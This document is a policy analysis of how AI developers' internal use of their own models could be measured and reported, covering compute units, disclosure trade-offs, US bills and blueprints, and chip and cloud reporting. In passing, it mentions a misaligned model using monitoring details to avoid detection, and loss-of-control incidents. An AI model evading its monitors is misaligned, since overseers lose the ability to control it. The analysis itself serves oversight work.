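If a developer reported internal use by activity, which activity ranked first could depend on whether it counted tokens, accelerator-hours or FLOP. The table gives an invented example for one month. A small model uses 10^11 FLOP per token to filter training data. A second model uses 10^12 FLOP per token to write synthetic data and run the research agents.

| Activity | Tokens | Accelerator-hours | FLOP |
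|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | **10 trillion** | 0.5 million | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Writing synthetic data | 1.5 trillion | 1.5 million | **1.5 × 10^24** |
| Running research agents | 0.9 trillion | **1.8 million** | 0.9 × 10^24 |

Filtering processes the most tokens because its small model needs little compute per token. Generating synthetic data takes the most arithmetic. The research agents use the most chip time because the example assumes their chips are often partly idle, for instance while an agent waits for a program to finish.

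Equal spending can buy quite different amounts of arithmetic, because how busy the chips are can vary widely in practice. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips achieve 15 to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training but only 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning, which involves a lot of inference. They also point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final training runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting.

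Accelerator-hours are probably the best single unit for comparing internal use with customers' use. A chip that is waiting for an internal agent is unavailable to customers even when it does little arithmetic. A developer can also get the hours from its job records without estimating the FLOP in each token. It would still need to convert the hours to H100-equivalents and say whether customers' hours include those on cloud companies' machines.

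### Trade secrets and racing

Companies have good reasons to keep their compute allocation confidential. Disclosing it could reveal a company's resources and the productivity of its research. Charnock and colleagues point out that it could also alert rivals to a new pre-training run long before the model's release.

A competitor deciding whether to cut its prices could use Anthropic's filing to estimate how much the company spends on computing for customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports revenue of $16.286 billion in the same six months. If customers accounted for less than a third of the compute bill, Anthropic spent less than about 18 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing for them.

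Anthropic published the information, which weakens the claim that a coarse split must stay secret. However, it did so to sell shares, and a private developer would not get that benefit. Rivals also know more about one another's computing than the objection implies. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, which both compete with its AI division.

Charnock and colleagues offer normalised summaries as one answer to the trade-secret objection. The internal share of inference is already normalised, because dividing by total inference removes the company's size. The share doesn't show how many chips the company has, whether it has started a new training run, or what it pays for computing, so it avoids most of the objection without making the measurement any worse.

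An index of internal use alone would be much less useful. If a company set its internal inference in January to 100 and reported 300 for June, readers would not know whether the internal share had risen or fallen.

Racing is a harder problem because reporting the share of inference used internally could itself encourage it. If one developer reports that this share has jumped from 15% to 35%, others may conclude that automated research is working and move their own chips to it. Charnock and colleagues would keep confidential any figures that might have this effect.

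Publishing the figure late would help somewhat. Anthropic's split for January to June became public on 26 October, almost four months after the period ended. If a company's compute spending grows fourfold a year, it doubles in six months, so a six-month-old figure describes a much smaller operation. A rival could still react to the trend, but would have less reason to hurry. The drawback is that the public would get later warning, and Chan and colleagues point out that many of their metrics already record automation only after it has happened.

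Publishing one more percentage might add little to the competitive pressure companies already feel. OpenAI has already reported that its median researcher's use of agents rose fourfold, and Anthropic's filing describes AI that improves its successors as central to the company's business. Secrecy can also push companies to race if they overestimate what their rivals are doing.

### Security, cost and unwelcome findings

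Security is a strong reason to keep some disclosures confidential, but not a company's total accelerator-hours. Details of how a company monitors its agents could help an attacker or a misaligned model avoid detection. Charnock and colleagues distinguish these safeguards from training methods that shape a model's behaviour, which companies can usually describe without exposing a specific weakness. A count of accelerator-hours reveals neither the safeguards nor the training methods. However, reporting hours for each model separately could alert thieves to a valuable unreleased model, so a public report should give only the company's total.

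Charnock and colleagues did not estimate the cost of reporting, but they expect most of it to come at the start, when a company lists its internal models and sets up a procedure. They expect each later report to cost much less. Chan and colleagues think that, to measure compute distribution, a company would need one program to label the jobs on its chips and another to label its agents' logs.

A company could reduce the work further by sampling. If it classified 10,000 accelerator-hours chosen independently at random and found that 15% were internal inference, the margin of error would be about 0.7 percentage points. Real jobs run for many hours on many chips, so the company would need a larger sample for the same precision, but it still wouldn't have to classify everything. Sampling would not settle how to classify a job that is both training and inference.

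Charnock and colleagues warn that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices closely, because they would have to disclose what they found. This is a serious objection to reports on failures of oversight, since a company can decide not to investigate. It applies less to accelerator-hours, which companies already record to manage costs. But a company could avoid reporting an awkward internal share by never sorting those hours into internal and external use, so a rule would have to require the sorting as well as the report.

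Confidential review, the usual reply to concerns about disclosure, protects a company's public reputation, but Charnock and colleagues concede that the reports could still trouble a regulator. A developer that fears new restrictions may therefore still prefer to report a low number, and it could get one by classifying borderline jobs as training.

Toner and colleagues raise a different concern about compulsory reports. Some workshop participants with government experience said AI companies already shared information willingly with officials. A legal duty could give company lawyers more control over what officials hear, and could fix a list of questions that soon goes out of date. A duty to report only two totals, internal inference and customers' inference, would leave most of this voluntary sharing unaffected. Congress is considering proposals to make internal use reportable, and the risk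 would be greater if they required a long questionnaire.

### What each compromise costs

The table lists the main ways to limit a disclosure and, for each, the objection it best addresses and the information readers would lose.

| Compromise | What it helps with most | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| A range, such as 10 to 20% | Trade secrets | Changes within the range |
| A delay of six months | Racing | Early warning of a shift |
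| A share of total inference | Trade secrets | The absolute amount of use |
| An index of internal use alone | Trade secrets | Both the absolute amount and the share |
| Confidential filing | Trade secrets, racing and public embarrassment | Everything, unless the regulator publishes a total |

A range is the compromise that gives up the least information for someone who wants to know how much AI use has no ordinary customer. A reader who learns that a company's internal share is between 10 and 20% can rule out both 2% and 40%, though a rise from 11 to 19% would not show. A rise from 19 to 21% would move the company into the next range and might look larger than it was. Publishing half-year ranges would prevent one unusual week from causing such a jump.

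Toner and colleagues suggest two tiers of disclosure, with sensitive details for the government and a more general report for the public. Each company could give the regulator its exact accelerator-hours for internal use every quarter, and the public could see the figure as a range six months later. Rivals would learn little they could act on quickly, and the regulator could check the published range against the exact figure.

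## US federal proposals to make internal use reportable

No federal law requires American developers to report how much they use their own models. Members of Congress, campaign groups and OpenAI have proposed ways to make internal use reportable, but most of these proposals would have developers describe risks, as the state laws do. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, comes closest to measuring the amount of use. It would require developers to file a confidential compute figure every quarter, but the figure would cover only research.

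### Who would report under the blueprint

The blueprint would apply to a developer that has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year and has either trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP or started a training run meant to reach that amount.

Neither test depends on revenue, so the law would cover a company that sold nothing and ran its models only for its own research. The heavier duties in the state laws would not apply to that company, because they start only above $500 million in revenue. The spending test has a smaller gap, because a developer could train one large model, spend little on training the next year, and fall outside the law while using the model heavily in-house.

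The blueprint defines "deployment" as both internal and external use, and its safety duties apply wherever the model runs and whoever runs it. A federal law written this way would avoid the European argument over whether an in-house model is on the market, and the risk that a state regulator counts only the machines in its own state.

### What developers would file

The blueprint's timetable is modeled on the reports that listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which include quarterly reports and prompt notices of major events. The table lists the measures the blueprint names.

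| Measure | When it is due | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of compute devoted to autonomous work, by category | Every quarter | Auditable records |
| Share of autonomous outputs that a person examined | Every quarter | Auditable records |
| State of human review | Every quarter | A predefined test of meaningful oversight |
| Researcher-equivalent hours | Every quarter, as a supplement | The developer's own estimate |
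| Material gains in research automation, and any safety measures they triggered | Within four business days of discovery | Auditable records |

The oversight test has four parts: whether people can and do step in before an AI system's output enters the wider research, whether the supervisor has enough information and resources, whether the review rules keep people in control of autonomous decisions, and whether the supervisor can still check each action properly given the volume and speed of the output. A developer would probably have to count outputs to assess the last part. If its agents made 2,000 code changes a day and 20 reviewers could each properly check ten a day, people could check only 10% of the changes.

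Americans for Responsible Innovation gives three reasons for singling out automated research. First, automation could speed up every other danger and move faster than the government's cycle of reviews. Second, human oversight shrinks as automation grows, so a reporting system is easier to set up early. Third, nobody outside the companies can tell whether automated research leads to runaway progress or stalls, because the evidence comes from internal use that companies have reasons to keep private.

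### What the compute share would leave open

"Compute devoted to autonomous work" could be counted in two ways. Suppose an agent uses 50 accelerator-hours to design an experiment and then starts the experiment, which uses another 10,000. A narrow count would include only the agent's 50 hours of inference, while a broad count would include all 10,050. Only the narrow count measures internal use of a model. The broad count measures how much of the research an AI system directs, which may be what officials most want to know. A developer could report a 200-fold change just by switching from one count to the other.

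The phrase "in each category" also needs a rule for combining the shares, and a regulator would need the size of each category to apply it. Suppose autonomous work uses half the compute for generating data and a tenth of the compute for experiments. If data generation takes 10 of every 100 units of compute and experiments take the rest, autonomous work uses 14% of the total. If data generation takes 90 units, autonomous work uses 46%.

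The blueprint would put only broad categories in the statute and leave measurement rules to the regulator, so that the system still works when companies change how they build AI. A regulator could therefore settle both points. Adding customers' use would be harder, since the filings concern research. Without customers' use, the figure would have the same limit as Anthropic's 12% for July, which covered only research compute.

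Frequent filing matters because internal use can grow quickly. Emberson found that coding-agent use at OpenAI was doubling roughly every month, which would mean eightfold growth between quarterly reports. The four-day notice would help only if the regulator defined a material change. A fixed trigger, such as a rise of ten percentage points in the autonomous share, would be easier to enforce than a general duty to report important developments.

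The public would see much less than the government. The government would publish an annual aggregate report, and developers would publish summaries for only one of the four disclosure categories, the one covering safety, evaluation and oversight. Trade secrets in the filings would be exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests. Under the blueprint, no developer would face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone, but findings could lead to stricter reporting duties, so a company would still have some reason to classify borderline work as human-led.

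### Two other blueprints

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, made 23 recommendations after more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July 2026. The letter called for the US government to help build the ability to pace automated AI research. In its first recommendation, the institute calls on companies to publish figures that include:

- how their use of AI for research is changing;
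- the ratio of compute for AI-designed experiments to compute for human-designed ones;
- how compute divides among pre-training, reinforcement learning, other post-training, other research and commercial inference.

The last item would supply the customer total missing from the advocacy group's quarterly filing. The breakdown would still need one more split, because reinforcement learning includes inference and "other research" combines synthetic data with other work. But an analyst could estimate the internal share much more closely from this breakdown than from any figure developers now publish regularly.

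The institute does not recommend a legal duty to publish these figures. Its second recommendation limits legal mandates to risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a model should behave. The institute is cautious because it wants to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused.

However, the institute also argues that the public interest in company-level information on automation outweighs commercial sensitivity, which is a better argument for requiring disclosure than for requesting it. Another of its criteria is that policy should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies. A voluntary system could do that, because a company that publishes its compute breakdown helps rivals that keep theirs secret.

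OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), released on 2 June, proposes a larger role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. Developers would share "appropriate" measurements of recursive self-improvement with CAISI. OpenAI uses the term for AI development that AI accelerates, not only for a model designing its successor without human help. Outside assessors would periodically check these measurements and assess highly capable internal deployments.

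OpenAI does not specify which measurements developers would share, in what unit or how often. CAISI would develop the methods first. This might produce better measures than a list fixed in law, but it depends on an agency that needs more money and staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that OpenAI's plan for CAISI to test models before release would bind companies only in proportion to the agency's capacity. The Institute for Progress says CAISI needs at least $84 million a year.

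OpenAI's plan for incident reports may also have a gap, because it covers critical incidents "involving deployed models" and the blueprint does not define "deployed". If the word means released to outsiders, a developer would not have to report a break-in by an internal-only research model, like the break-in at Hugging Face a month after the blueprint.

### The FRONTIER Act

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, first put forward a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft stayed close to the state laws. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to establish public safety frameworks, according to a report carried by ArcaMax. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identifies a difference from the state laws that matters for internal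 use: an incident could count as critical without causing actual harm, although the definition left out models that deceive their developers.

The two representatives then introduced a narrower bill on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The July text, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so separate provisions cover internal use. The bill requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer decides whether to use a model internally, and does not include California's condition that the use be extensive. The developer must also send the Commerce Department a summary of "an assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use at least every three months, or on another schedule that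 the department accepts.

The summary does not have to include any usage or compute figure. The bill lets the department set the "approaches, formats, and procedures" for reports, and an official could try to use that power to require a figure for accelerator-hours. A developer could object that a format governs how it presents an assessment and cannot add a new subject. The department would have clearer authority over incident reports, because the bill lets it require additional information in them by regulation. It could ask how many hours the model had run internally before the incident, which would let officials calculate a failure rate as well as count failures.

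More incidents would be reportable than in California. Loss of control would count even if nobody is hurt, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably have required a report within 72 hours. The report would have to state whether the incident involved internal use.

The July text also has a weakness in that its definition of a large frontier developer excludes companies with little revenue. The company and its affiliates must have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and taken in more than $50 million in revenue. A laboratory that spent $3 billion and earned $20 million would therefore owe no internal-use summaries, even though a company that sells almost nothing may have the highest share of internal use.

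The table compares this text with the three blueprints.

| Question | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Institute for Progress, recommendation 1 | OpenAI | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does "deployment" include internal use? | Yes | No definition, but the figures cover internal use | Unclear for incidents; assessments cover internal use | No, but separate duties cover it |
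| Usage or compute figure | Autonomous share of research compute | Compute breakdown, including commercial inference | Measurements that CAISI would help develop | None |
| How often | Quarterly, plus four-day notices | No schedule | Periodically | Every three months or on an agreed schedule |
| Who receives it | Federal government | The public | CAISI | Commerce Department; state attorneys general who opt in |
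| What is public | Annual aggregate and one category of summaries | Most of it, if companies agree | How companies track self-improvement | Frameworks and a list of large developers, but not the summaries |

### Knowing whom to ask

Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, the Department of Energy would run a testing programme and could request data from developers of advanced models. For models used only inside the company, the department would face the same circular problem as the EU's AI Office. It would need to know that a developer has such a model before requesting data about it, but that data may be the only evidence that the model exists.

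Registration would partly solve the problem. Under the July FRONTIER text, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, and the department would publish a list of the companies that had filed one. Officials would then know which companies to ask, including any that had never released a model. But the statement covers owners, offices and contacts, so officials would still not know which models were in use.

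Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, was introduced in June 2026 and would require developers to report on some of those models. As the Institute for Progress describes it, the bill covers internal-only models that have shown "when unprompted" that they can materially accelerate or automate AI research. Most research agents work on instructions from staff, so a company could argue that even a very capable one had never met this condition. The requirement also depends on what the model can do, so it would apply whether the company ran one copy or a million.

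Requiring every covered developer to file quarterly avoids most of the circularity, because the regulator gets the information without having to request it first. The regulator could then limit its requests to figures that look wrong.

By December 2026, Congress had turned to bills with stronger powers. Transformer, an AI policy publication, describes three in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026): a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

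The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Months of internal use before release would not need approval unless the law defined release to include giving a model to staff. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and let officials require limits on how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The evaluators could find in-house models without having to guess which company to ask, but they would still need a common definition of internal inference to compare companies.

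The Senate has also considered a narrower measure. Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce the measure's disclosure requirements for certain AI companies.

### What the June executive order collects

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework that is already operating. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes its main known feature: the government can get access to top models up to 30 days before release. Officials can use that access to test what a model can do, but they cannot learn from access alone how long the developer's staff have used it or how much computing they used. Because the 30 days are counted back from release, a model the developer plans to keep in-house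 may never enter the process.

The framework might collect more than this, but outsiders cannot check. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which the Center for Democracy and Technology also signed, called for the framework's publication and argued that unaccountable governance of such an important technology conflicts with democratic values. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not release information about it. Parts of a testing plan may need to stay secret, but a blank form listing the kinds of data a developer supplies would be much less sensitive and would show whether the government asks about usage.

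In October the White House added a second voluntary channel, a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, to carry out an accord with six frontier developers. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. Such a body could agree on how to count internal inference sooner than Congress could pass a law, since its members know their own records, but they would be writing the definitions for their own reports. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* argues that self-regulation can work but needs the government and others to take part.

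### Would the state reports survive?

Congress can preempt, or displace, state laws on a subject. A federal law could therefore end the confidential summaries that developers send to the states, even if it didn't require developers to report any usage figure instead.

The June discussion draft would probably have gone furthest in overriding state AI laws. It proposed preempting them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the wording could reach all three state frontier laws. Stan's September article, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), describes a separate Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. OpenAI wants Congress to build on the three state laws and then preempt state laws on the same risks.

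The July version of the FRONTIER Act was narrower. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill, writes that it would override new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. PolicyRisk, which publishes summaries of bills, also says it would bar new state obligations in those areas. On that reading, California could keep its existing summaries, which don't include figures. The most promising way to add figures is for New York's financial regulator to use its rulemaking power to require developers to report accelerator-hours, but a developer could argue that such a rule was a new obligation and therefore void.

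Transformer reports that none of the three leading bills would now override stronger state laws. Similarly, under the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, compliance with federal law would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal duty covered the same conduct and was at least as protective. Developers might therefore have to submit both a quarterly federal report on research automation and California's summary, which covers catastrophic risk from all internal use of frontier models.

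Supporters of preemption want to spare companies from differing state rules, and Obernolte's co-sponsors promise developers a single national standard. A single standard would be especially useful for statistics. If California counted reinforcement learning as training, New York counted it as inference and Illinois let each company choose, the same developer could truthfully report three different shares for internal use. One federal definition would make the figures comparable and remove the question of which state's machines to count.

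Opponents reply that federal legislation may weaken regulation overall by displacing state laws. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups urged Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal standards. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the June draft the best federal framework proposed by then, but concludes that its sweeping preemption makes it harmful on balance as written.

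On measuring internal use, the opponents have the better case against the bills whose contents are known. The patchwork argument depends on states already requiring conflicting usage figures, but no state requires any. The July FRONTIER text doesn't require them either, so preemption would prevent states from experimenting without producing a national figure. Congress could get most of the benefit of uniformity by defining internal inference, customers' inference and the accelerator-hour, and requiring any state that asks for usage figures to use those definitions. New York could then collect figures first, and a later federal regulator could compare them with its own.

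## Reports on computing capacity and training runs

Officials could put off defining internal inference by counting machines and training runs, which are easier to define. The United States came close to doing this in 2024. Its plan would have shown how much computing power the largest American companies had, and so the most AI they could run, but not how they divided that power between training models and using them, or between their own work and their customers'.

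### Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 proposal

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report (Federal Register, 2023). Companies developing powerful general-purpose models would report their training plans, security measures, safety test results and who held the models' parameters. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster (a group of machines networked to work on one job) would report its location and total computing power.

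The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent companies a compulsory survey in January 2024. In September it published a proposal in the Federal Register (2024) for permanent quarterly reporting, with slightly different thresholds.

| Threshold | Executive Order 14110 | September 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
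| Training mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster's peak speed | 10^20 operations a second | More than 10^20 operations a second |
| Network between machines | Over 100 gigabits a second | Over 300 gigabits a second |
| Site | A single data centre | No such condition |

It takes about 50,500 H100 chips to reach 10^20 operations a second with 8-bit numbers. Chips handle 16-bit numbers about half as fast, and neither text specifies which precision to use, so a company that counted 16-bit operations could own 100,000 H100s before it had to report.

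Under the proposal, a company would email BIS every quarter if it had carried out a covered training run or acquired a covered cluster, or planned to within six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. The questions would have to cover the subjects listed in the order, but BIS could add others.

Officials could have used that freedom to ask how many accelerator-hours each cluster spent on inference, and for whom. The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the President gather information for studies of what American industry can supply for national defence. BIS's other surveys under the act already cover production, employment and finances. BIS justified the reports partly by the need to judge the industry's international competitiveness, which is hard to do without knowing how companies use their computers. It could have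 given the same reason to a developer who objected that its chatbot traffic has nothing to do with defence.

The proposal also had a gap, for inference in particular. It covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, but not running one. On a literal reading, a company that bought a cluster and used it only for inference would have had no new activity to report. After confirming this for seven consecutive quarters, it could have stopped writing to BIS, even if the cluster ran at full load every day. The executive order covered anyone who possessed a cluster, so BIS might have closed this gap in a final rule.

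President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the law firm King & Spalding. BIS had not finished the rule by then, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, and it never issued one, so the quarterly reports never became compulsory. Three days after the revocation, Trump told his advisers to identify actions taken under the old order that conflicted with his own AI policy, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*. A later administration could revive the reporting requirement without a new statute as long as the Defense Production Act remains in force.

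The EU's AI Act also sets a threshold for training runs, at 10^25 FLOP, but none for computing clusters. It places duties on companies that develop, supply or use AI, so a company doesn't have to report under the Act merely because it owns or rents out a cluster.

### One cluster, two uses

Suppose a company owns a cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP a second, right at the threshold. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume that the cluster achieves 40% of its peak, or 4 × 10^19 useful FLOP a second. If the company trains a model, the cluster reaches the 10^26 threshold in about 29 days:

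10^26 / (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds

The company could instead use the cluster for inference. A model needs roughly two operations per token for each parameter it uses, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. The same useful throughput would then give about 17 trillion tokens a day:

(4 × 10^19) / (2 × 10^11) = 200 million tokens a second

Real inference often achieves lower utilisation than this because a model generates its answer one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory. The cluster would produce about 2 to 9 trillion tokens a day at the 5 to 20% utilisation that Denain and Wu assumed for reinforcement learning.

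| Use over 29 days | Result | Capacity in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Training at 40% utilisation | One model trained with 10^26 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP a second |
| Inference at 40% utilisation | About 500 trillion tokens | 10^20 FLOP a second |
| Inference at 10% utilisation | About 125 trillion tokens | 10^20 FLOP a second |
| None | Nothing | 10^20 FLOP a second |

The capacity report is the same in every row, so it shows the maximum possible use but not the actual use. If the cluster has 50,500 H100s, it can supply at most about 1.2 million accelerator-hours a day. An official could reject a claim that it ran 2 million hours of inference in a day, but could not tell whether it ran 1.2 million hours or none. The report also gives no reason to assume that most of the hours went to customers. The Institute for Progress writes that leading AI companies now use more of their computing power to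 develop their next models than to serve the public.

Reports on training runs could narrow the range. If the owner also disclosed that it had trained one model with 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation, an official could work out that the run used about 32% of the computing capacity available in a 91-day quarter. Inference could then have used no more than 68%. That 68% would also include experiments and idle time, so inference's actual share could still be close to zero.

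### What the thresholds miss

A training threshold is based on the computing used to make a model, which stays the same however much people use the model afterwards. If the company in the example trained its model in 29 days and then used the whole cluster for inference for six months, inference would take about six times as much computing as training, but the model's training figure would still be 10^26 FLOP.

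A company can also run a great deal of inference without training anything. If it downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, it has no training run to report.

Even within research, a threshold for single runs covers only part of the compute. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the final training runs of OpenAI's released models took only about a tenth of its research compute in 2024. A developer might run hundreds of experiments that together use far more than 10^26 FLOP without having to report any of them, as long as each stayed below the threshold. A run above the threshold may include some inference. The 2024 proposal defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, so the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning would count as training.

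The cluster threshold has a similar bias, because it applies only to machines on a very fast network. Training one model on tens of thousands of chips requires such a network because the chips constantly exchange results, but serving a model requires much less communication, since each copy can run on a small group of chips. An owner could split 200,000 H100s among eight separate data centres, with 25,000 in each, and stay below the threshold at every site. Together, those chips could produce about four times as many tokens as the cluster in the example.

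### Cloud companies and their customers

Many developers rent computers from cloud companies, which could report some of what developers don't. Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report when a foreign customer used their computers to train a large model. The department proposed a rule in January 2024. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024), the rule would generally require cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report large training runs.

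Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that, under the proposed rule, a cloud company would have to report a transaction if it knew, or was aware of a high probability, that the transaction could result in a model useful for malicious hacking. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. The proposal rested on both Biden's order and one that Trump signed in January 2021, so revoking Biden's order removed only part of its legal basis.

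This rule would do little to measure internal use, even if the department finished it. It would not cover American customers, including OpenAI when it rents machines from Microsoft. A foreign customer that rented 50,000 chips purely for inference would have to prove its identity, but there would be no training run to report. The order listed identity records that resellers should keep, including means of payment, internet addresses and login times, which could show who controlled an account but not what the machines did.

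Cloud companies have a more useful number, the total accelerator-hours each customer rents, which they can add up because they typically bill for machines by the hour. An official who collected those totals would know how much computing a developer rents without relying on the developer. The cloud company might be unable to break the hours down by use, because a customer that rents whole machines can run whatever it likes on them.

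In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted a rule that makes some data centre operators check their customers more closely. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that since 2009 BIS had treated cloud computing capacity as outside the export rules. A Chinese company could therefore rent, in a third country, chips that it could not import. The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a supplier to get a licence to export advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to give significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

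The threshold is much lower than the one in the 2024 proposal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres linked to work as one count together, which makes it harder to avoid the rule by spreading chips across sites. Operators that already served these customers have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence.

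To comply, an operator has to add up the capacity it provides to one group of customers. It may also need to know what they use it for, because commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, are exempt from the licence requirement. The exemption suggests that regulators are willing to base an operator's duties on a workload's purpose. But here the purpose only helps determine who needs a licence, and BIS would need a separate requirement to learn how many hours went to each purpose.

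### Chip sellers and owners

Chipmakers could provide a count that does not depend on developers or cloud companies. The Institute for Progress recommends that BIS ensure American chipmakers know who their customers are, and use that information to maintain a registry of AI chips. The institute mainly wants to keep chips from untrusted buyers, but officials could also use the registry to estimate each owner's total capacity. The institute assumes that tighter controls on chipmaking equipment will leave American companies producing virtually all AI chips. If Chinese production grew despite the controls, the registry would cover a shrinking share of the world's capacity.

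BIS already receives, or will soon receive, part of this information. The November rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. These reports should help officials count the chips that American companies install in the five countries. They will not cover chips that a developer buys for a data centre in Ohio, because that sale is not an export.

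The US government has dropped two broader systems. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have created a worldwide licensing system. BIS never enforced it and formally rescinded it in the November rule. In March 2026 the Commerce Department also withdrew a draft rule that would have restricted AI chip exports anywhere in the world without American approval, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Licensing under either system would probably have given officials a fairly complete record of legal chip exports.

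Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to detect whether someone has diverted an exported chip to a forbidden destination. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the method could be inspections of data centres, statements by companies or signals from the chips themselves. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements potentially infeasible, but Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could do the tracking.

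In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the version a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose among the methods and gives it up to a year to impose one. Rehman also objects that the bill provides for periodic rather than surprise inspections, so an owner could move chips before the inspectors arrived. Negotiators are considering adding the bill to the annual defence act. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

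Location data would make a registry more accurate, because a record of sale becomes outdated once the buyer moves or resells the chip. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* describes location verification as a way to help regulators determine where chips are. A chip verified to be in Singapore could be training a model there, serving customers in Paris or sitting idle. Someone would have to monitor or test the workload itself to establish what the chip was doing.

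### Rented and foreign machines

Adding up reports from all these companies could count the same chips more than once. Suppose an investment firm buys 50,000 chips and leases them to a cloud company, which rents them to a developer. The chipmaker reports selling 50,000 chips, the cloud company reports having capacity of 50,000, and the developer reports using 50,000. The three reports add up to 150,000 chips. A regulator could avoid this by counting only the chips that owners hold and using the other reports to see who controls them at a given time.

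The 2024 proposal did not make clear who would report a rented cluster. The cloud company owned it, but a developer with a long, exclusive lease might also have "come into possession" of it. The proposal covered American companies and their foreign branches, but a foreign subsidiary is a separate company under another country's law. A Malaysian subsidiary's cluster might therefore have gone unreported even if engineers in California used it all day.

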